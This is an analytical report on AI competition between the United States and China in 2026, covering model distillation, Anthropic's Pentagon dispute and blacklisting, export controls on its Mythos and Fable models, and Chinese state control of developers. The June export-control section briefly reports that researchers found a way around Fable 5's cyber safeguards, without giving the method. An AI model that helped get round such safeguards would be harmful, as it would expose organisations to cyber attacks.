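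These details make it hard to believe that no copying happened, but they don't show how much it helped. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. Some of the agencies' evidence is also odd. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use and adapt.

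Chinese commentators reply that every AI company uses distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic is also in an awkward position to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

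The copying developer gets training data for far less than it would have cost to produce, while the American developer earns some subscription fees but faces a stronger competitor. Only the American developers can close this channel directly. They can check customers' identities, hide their models' reasoning and tell one another about suspicious accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information through an industry body. These measures cost money and make the products less convenient. The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, but a customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

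Chinese companies can also leak information to the United States. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' prompts to Claude and passing off the replies as their own. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, some of these prompts contained sensitive military and government data, which would have ended up on an American company's servers.

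### Bans on Chinese-owned customers

A developer can also refuse to serve its rivals at all. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported country, wherever it operates. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Because the rule is based on ownership rather than nationality, a Chinese citizen who works for a French bank can still use Claude, but a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba can't.

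Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries can buy AI services from Anthropic's competitors. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military. The sales were legal. OpenAI said it blocks access from inside China but allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its services from approved countries.

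Anthropic's ban is therefore a small example of unilateral restraint. Anthropic loses the revenue, its competitors gain some of it, and Chinese companies lose access to one of several good models. The ban mostly stops companies that are honest about who owns them, and all the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026 came after it. A government could impose the same limits on every American developer, and by July the US government had blocked direct Chinese access to a few of the strongest models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

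### Open-weight models

Banning certain customers can't keep them from using an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't know who its users are. American companies have published such models, and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. But Chinese developers have made publication central to their strategy, and they have commercial reasons for it that would hold even if Beijing had no policy in favour of open models.

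A foreign business that doesn't trust a Chinese company with its data can still download the company's model and run it on its own computers. Publishing a model also lets a developer with few chips reach many users, because the users supply the hardware. Outside programmers find faults in the model and build tools for it without pay. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit from a free model if customers run it on Alibaba's servers. When a company that is behind gives its model away, it also makes it harder for the leaders to charge high prices.

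The strategy has won users abroad, including in the United States. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one downloaded copy may serve many customers or none.

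These models usually trail the American ones by months, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may have been trained on data from a very recent one. The US agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models that summer. British and American testers still found K3 far behind the leading models at cyber tasks, possibly because distillation can copy only what a model outputs, and American models refuse many cyber requests.

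American companies that use Chinese open models benefit from them, while those that sell competing models lose business. Only a model's developer, or a government with power over the developer, can decide not to publish it, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, they would lose many of their foreign users. An American ban on Chinese open models would make American businesses pay more for AI and wouldn't affect users elsewhere.

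### Staff and published research

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that customers can't get from a model, such as which experiments failed. They keep this knowledge even if their employer forbids them to take files. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worked at the Chinese company Baidu's laboratory in California before joining Google and then OpenAI. Yao Shunyu, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI, moved to Tencent in 2025.

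Governments can refuse visas or restrict what foreign employees may see. American export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, although most AI research isn't on the control list. Going further would do the United States considerable harm because its laboratories recruit so many people from abroad, including from China. Suspicion alone can drive people away. A different researcher, also called Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and cited the company's hostile statements about China as a major reason.

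Published research has done more than any single employee to spread the technology. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and anyone could build one. Knowledge passed in the other direction in January 2025, when China's DeepSeek published how it had trained R1 to reason. In Gan's model, publishing everything immediately would remove the incentive to race, but each developer can stop publishing whenever it likes. A developer that stops loses outside criticism, and probably also some researchers who want credit for their work.

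### What leakage does to racing incentives

A lead that rivals can copy is worth less, so leakage gives companies less reason to race for one. But it also puts a competitor closer behind the leader, which makes slowing down more dangerous to its position. Both effects fit into Gan's condition for companies that are racing:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three companies and half of the industry's final value going only to the winner (π = 0.5), a company accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3%. Now suppose that leakage brings a Chinese company into the contest as a fourth competitor and also halves the winner's share to 0.25, because the others can copy much of what the winner has:

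4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 0.25 = 1% + 5.6% = 6.6%

The companies now need a smaller gain to accept a month's delay, so they go slower than before. If the fourth company arrives and the winner's share stays at half, the gain they need rises to about 12.3% and they go faster. The effects of the extra company and the smaller winner's share cancel out when that share is about 32%. Gan didn't model leakage, and nobody knows the real values, but the calculation shows that leakage slows the race only if it takes away a large part of the prize.

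Distillation might not take away much of what the winner of the AI race gains. A distiller needs a model's answers, so it can't copy a strongest model that a developer keeps for internal use. Leaks could then keep Chinese rivals close throughout the race without reducing the winner's gains, which would be the worst combination for safety. The fear of copying also gives developers a reason to keep their strongest models private, where outsiders can't test them. So far copying hasn't visibly discouraged investment, though American companies might have spent even more without it.

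Leakage also affects how risky it would be for the United States to slow down. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, as the US agencies claim, then Chinese developers depend on American progress and would also slow down once they had caught up with the models available to copy. The United States would lose most of its lead but might not fall far behind. If Chinese developers could easily advance on their own, an American slowdown would be riskier, but distillation would matter less than the agencies say. Politicians who warn about both distillation and an American slowdown are making different assumptions about how capable Chinese developers are.

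## How the United States government has responded

American politicians worry that technology will leak to China and that caution will erode the United States' lead. In 2026 policy shifted from the second concern to the first. On 21 May President Trump called off signing an order on testing AI models because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Three weeks later his Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them for all users.

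Washington has used or threatened to use six instruments on frontier developers. The table arranges them from support to compulsion.

| Instrument | What it gives the government | What a company can refuse | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Use of the best models | Any contract or term it dislikes | Anthropic wouldn't drop its last two limits on military use |
| Help with power and permits | More data centres on American soil | All of it | Many projects still stall |
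| Testing before release | Early knowledge of what a model can do | Everything, on paper | It covers only the companies that agree |
| Blacklisting as a supplier | A way to shut out one supplier and warn the rest | Nothing, but it can sue | Anthropic kept its limits, and a court struck down most of the measures |
| Export licensing of models | Power to take a model off the market within hours | Nothing, but it can sue | Americans lost the models along with foreigners |
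| Emergency powers | Possibly a model on the government's own terms | Very little | Not yet used to obtain a model |

### Contracts, permits and testing

Bowne surveyed and interviewed leaders of AI companies and found that they like contracts they can negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work goes on. Anthropic's early dealings with the Pentagon went well. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. But a contract gives the government little hold over a company with many other customers. The agreement was worth at most $50 million per half-year, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026:

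$50 million ÷ $16,300 million ≈ 0.3%

Electricity and building permits matter more to a developer than a contract of that size. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. These measures put more compute in the United States but give officials no say over what companies train on it. They also can't remove most of the local obstacles that held up projects in 2026, because states, counties and utilities control many of the permits and much of the power supply.

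The government has used safety testing to learn about companies' AI models. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to share their safety test results with the government. Trump, who had called the requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices", rescinded the order within hours of taking office (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). Voluntary agreements remained, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for publishing the results.

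### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI, which left little room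 for the kind of negotiation Bowne's companies wanted.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control such weapons and that surveillance law predated what AI can do with data about Americans. Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. Both sides accepted that the military must obey the law, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may add its own limits where it thinks the law has fallen behind the technology.

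The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government then took three measures:

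- On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during that time.
- The same day Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence.
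- In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It had never done this to an American company before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The government based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. Michael wrote that an AI model is a black box, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had sought a role in approving operations. He also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

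Lin found little to support this. Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government's lawyers later dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. The allegation about an approval role came from a meeting on exceptions to the two limits. By Michael's account, Anthropic said at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to call for permission in real time. A general could reasonably object to that arrangement, but it is very different from sabotage. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

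The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026), so the company sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond first. The law also gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

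The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the other designation, gave the Pentagon's judgment much more weight. In April it refused to suspend that designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and rejected the claim of retaliation. The dissenting judge disagreed about whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

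Anthropic therefore remains shut out of military contracts, but Lin's ruling stopped the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the court had not decided by mid-November. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a government that dislikes a model can just not buy it. As an objection to the boycott, that seems right. The Pentagon has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier whose terms it can't accept, but this doesn't explain why an aircraft maker shouldn't use Claude for its payroll. The boycott also gave the government its real leverage, since Anthropic could easily afford to lose a $200 million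 agreement. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't rebut, the full set of measures would have cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon for classified work within about a day of the move against Anthropic. As when Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers, the company held to a limit and a competitor took the business.

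Hegseth has not carried out his other threat, which was to invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets a president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make developers report their tests, but using it to obtain a model against its owner's will would go much further. The act is easiest to apply to something a company already sells, and Anthropic has never sold Claude for the two uses in dispute. Unless it nationalised the company, the government would also need Anthropic's staff to build the next model, and they could resign. Lin saw a contradiction in the two threats, since invoking the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while blacklisting the company meant treating it as a danger.

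### The order of 12 June 2026

The next dispute was over who could use Anthropic's models, rather than what they could be used for. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. It then released Fable 5, which is built on Mythos 5 and has safeguards meant to block access to the underlying model's strongest cyber abilities. In June, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards, according to public reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

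On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned both models off for every customer. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

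Lawyers call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have often used such letters to stop chips and chipmaking machines from going to specific buyers in China. A letter takes effect at once, whereas a public rule would give the buyer time to stock up. Officials had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

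The department cited two powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers raise several doubts about whether these powers reach so far:

- **The model.** Export law covers technology that people need to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't identify any such item.
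- **Remote use.** A customer sends questions over the internet and gets answers back, while the model stays on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department itself advised that using software remotely in this way was not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it.
- **The countries.** The rule on military intelligence applies to certain countries, but the letter also covered Britons and Canadians.

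A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order had taken effect immediately despite doubts about its legality, and Commerce lifted it less than three weeks after issuing it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the intervention also worried other developers and their customers.

The government had a serious case. If the safeguards on a public model fail, a foreign intelligence service could use it to find unknown flaws and write attacks, and the danger lasts as long as the model is available. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of misuse by foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. Anthropic had done much to establish that basis by telling the public that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that a government eventually believes such statements.

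Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one specific instance, and that people could get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. If so, withdrawing Fable removed little danger. Outsiders couldn't judge this claim, because the department published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and open process for doing so.

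The order's breadth is the hardest part to defend. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the order might send Chinese-born researchers back to China, which would help the rival the order was meant to hinder.

The Commerce Department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners that the government had approved, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. It also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. On 30 June the department ended the licence requirement for both models, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce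 Department terminated export controls*, 2026).

### The 30-day framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump had signed a revised version of the order he called off in May. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the first draft gave the government 90 days to review a model and the final one 30. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks officials to design a voluntary process that works roughly as follows:

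1. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends government networks, decides how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified.
2. A developer asks whether its new model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners who get the model next, so that organisations such as utilities can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

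One clause bars using the order to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned that the process would have gaps if big developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the dangers. It also noted that government systems would become a target if they held sensitive details about models.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework doesn't cover open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that it also relies on cooperation that Chinese laboratories have no reason to give.

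The new policy affected OpenAI before the framework existed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company didn't want the arrangement to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

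### Is it licensing?

Conner argues in Lawfare and in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. In Conner's view, the administration has assumed a licensing authority's power to decide what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public can buy it, without a law from Congress. Developers go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic, so the framework is voluntary "in name only".

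The complaint also comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order, and thought GPT-5.6 proved it right (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) treats the OpenAI case as settling whether Anthropic was a special target.

But the evidence doesn't fully support the argument. Commerce acted against Anthropic after a report of failed safeguards, and no public evidence shows that the company had refused a review. OpenAI agreed to wait, so its case doesn't show what the government would have done if it had refused. The administration might have had no legal way to stop GPT-5.6, or it might have sent another letter.

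Conner is right about the practical result, since OpenAI held back a finished product until officials allowed its release. The arrangement is in one respect worse than a formal licence, because a licence applicant can normally find out what the test is, how long a decision will take and how to appeal, while a developer facing this system knows much less. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and review by the courts. That would keep the useful part of the arrangement, since a government that discovers a truly dangerous model shouldn't have to depend on its maker's goodwill.

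### Delay, knowledge and leverage

These interventions probably slowed AI development very little, although RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Anthropic's two models were off the market for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 went out to a small group about 12 days before its broad launch was approved. Neither company had to stop training new models. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for those 18 days, the delay would have equaled about a twelfth of the seven-month American lead. Locking foreign employees out of their own company's best models may have harmed research more than losing customers did, since losing customers frees compute that researchers could use.

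A regular 30-day review wouldn't add up to a long delay either. Each model would reach the public up to a month later, but the next one could already be in training, so the time between releases would stay about the same. This changes if the best model is also the best tool for building its successor and the review keeps the developer's own staff from using it, as the June letter did for foreign employees.

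The government has learned more, though mostly about cyber attacks and mostly from companies. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before giving outsiders access to the model, and another company reported the hole in Fable's safeguards. The NSA's classified tests should make officials less dependent on what developers tell them, but they measure cyber abilities, which are only part of what makes a model dangerous. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protecting systems from attack. Blacklisting Anthropic makes it harder for the government to learn about AI models. After Trump's February order, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and other agencies blocked Claude entirely.

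The government's clearest gain was leverage over individual companies, but that leverage has limits. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, it was enough to make OpenAI postpone a launch. Anthropic, however, kept its two restrictions, and investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November. Developers seem willing to give up a few weeks of sales to keep officials happy, but a company that sees a restriction as part of its mission may accept much larger losses.

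Leverage of this kind, unlike a rule that applies to every company, holds back one company while its rivals continue, as OpenAI did when it took the Pentagon's classified work. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Conner warns that a president could delay one developer's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute has a similar worry about companies out of political favour (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). A developer facing this risk has good reason to put its effort into staying friendly with the White House, which doesn't make its models safer.

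## How China's government steers its private developers

Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has, and the history of the leading developers mostly supports this. American officials have dealt with developers one at a time, using powers that courts can question, and many people in Washington picture China as the opposite, a single state programme in which companies carry out Beijing's plan. That picture has some basis, since Beijing has had a plan to lead in AI since 2017 and its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make the country technologically self-reliant.

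### How the companies arose

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers from the United States in late 2022. The US government cut off their access to the best chips in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Z.ai was founded before these shocks, in 2019, and Moonshot and DeepSeek after them, in 2023. ByteDance and Alibaba could fund models from their other businesses. Alibaba also backs Moonshot, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026), even though Moonshot's Kimi models compete with Alibaba's Qwen.

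DeepSeek least resembles a state programme. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the American export controls, and it funded DeepSeek without outside investors. Liang said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on chips and had never been money.

The Chinese state helped DeepSeek indirectly, mainly by funding the universities that trained its researchers. Regulators also hindered it in 2024 by tightening the rules on computer-driven share trading, the business that funded its models. There is little public evidence that officials had chosen DeepSeek as a national champion before it released R1 on 20 January 2025. That day, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. Four weeks later, Liang and Alibaba's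 co-founder Jack Ma were in the audience when President Xi Jinping addressed the country's leading entrepreneurs.

Competition among these companies is so harsh that Chinese commentators call it *neijuan*, or "involution", a struggle that exhausts everyone and leaves nobody ahead. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made their own cuts within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made its 75% price cut on V4 Pro permanent. Lin also describes companies offering millions to hire one another's researchers, which is easy when the leading laboratories are all within a two-hour flight of one another.

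Dixit's model of competing exporters implied that Beijing should hold its companies back, and the government has campaigned against involution, or excessive competition, since 2024. DeepSeek's latest price cut suggests that the campaign has had little effect on AI prices. Local governments make the problem worse by spending a good deal of state money on companies that compete with each other. More than thirty provincial-level governments back their own AI companies, and Anhui's development plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments, not national security or instructions from Beijing.

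### Money, vouchers and chips

National funds are large, but the big companies' own budgets are larger. In January 2025 state investors set up a fund for the AI industry with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. A month later Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The government also announced a venture fund in March 2025 that aims to mobilise 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion, but it will do so over 20 years and across several technologies:

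$138 billion ÷ 20 years ≈ $7 billion a year

State money matters more to start-ups that have no rich parent company. In March 2025 Z.ai, a Beijing company, raised roughly $250 million from funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

Many cities also give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting compute. The Financial Times found in 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. In July 2025, Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for them. Vouchers can help a small company train a specialised model, but they do little for a frontier developer, because a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs nearly 500 times Shanghai's whole allocation.

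Pressure to use Chinese chips affects the leading developers much more. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported two months later that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic chips, and some local governments offered such sites cheaper electricity. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model came out late.

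In that case, the government's wish for self-reliance slowed China's best-known developer. The policy may still succeed. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips, and the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that training a model that large on domestic hardware would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022.

### Registration and the Party

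Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before opening them to the Chinese public. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Registration lets officials delay any product in China, but the requirement applies only to services offered there, so a developer that only publishes a model for download abroad does not have to register it.

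The Communist Party's influence is harder to measure. Companies must allow Party members on their staff to form a Party organisation. In 2021 a state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist state intelligence work. Since the campaign against Jack Ma, executives probably also do much of what officials want without being asked, which leaves no record for outsiders to study.

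### The Manus case

The government still has power over a company after the company leaves China. In March 2025, Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. That spring the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

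Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. What followed took about eight months:

- Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly after the announcement. Meta said that the deal complied fully with the law (ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).
- In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds.
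- By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out. The founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.
- On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete whatever they had generated since the day of the purchase (ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

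Meta's acquisition of Manus was undone after the sale had gone through. Even the state newspaper China Daily calls this a rare unwinding in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Beijing asked an American company to give up a Singapore company, and Meta had practical reasons to comply. Its sites are blocked in China, but advertisers based there brought it about $18 billion in 2024.

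Manus moved abroad partly to satisfy American rules, but the move then brought it into conflict with Chinese rules. In early June Beijing issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data, and it has investigated other AI start-ups that moved abroad. These measures keep technology in the country, but they also make Chinese start-ups worth less to foreign investors, who can no longer count on selling them to an American buyer.

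### Engineers who need permission to travel

Engineers can take knowledge abroad even if their company isn't sold. China has long restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to the Korean news site inews24. According to reports in March 2025, some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Since early 2026, the authorities have required leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel abroad.

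In September the government went further, requiring the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. New exit-entry rules that took effect the same month let officials stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving (Prior, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, 2026).

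The limits probably keep senior people in China, especially when their families need permission too, but they may push younger people to leave. Bloomberg pointed out that ambitious specialists may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to hold back. American laboratories would readily hire them at that stage.

### Why Beijing allows open models

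China's government forbids some AI engineers to take holidays abroad, yet it lets their companies publish their best models for anyone to download. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists the benefits to Beijing of releasing models openly. DeepSeek showed the world that China was less far behind than most people had thought. People who build on Chinese models may come to think better of China, and undercutting American developers is a way to retaliate against the chip controls.

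Kyle Chan, who researches Chinese technology, told Scientific American that the chip shortage also makes publishing more attractive to the companies. In The Decoder, Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, attributes 75% of Beijing's tolerance to "strategic blindness", because he thinks the Communist Party doesn't see AI as an existential threat. He attributes most of the rest to the shortage of compute.

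Ball's explanation is hard to reconcile with what Chinese officials did in 2026. People who spoke to Reuters said the officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). In June and July, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

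Xi then told an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers thought this settled the matter, but Webster points out that the same speech also called for "security and controllability" and for better safeguards against loss of control, so it committed Xi to very little.

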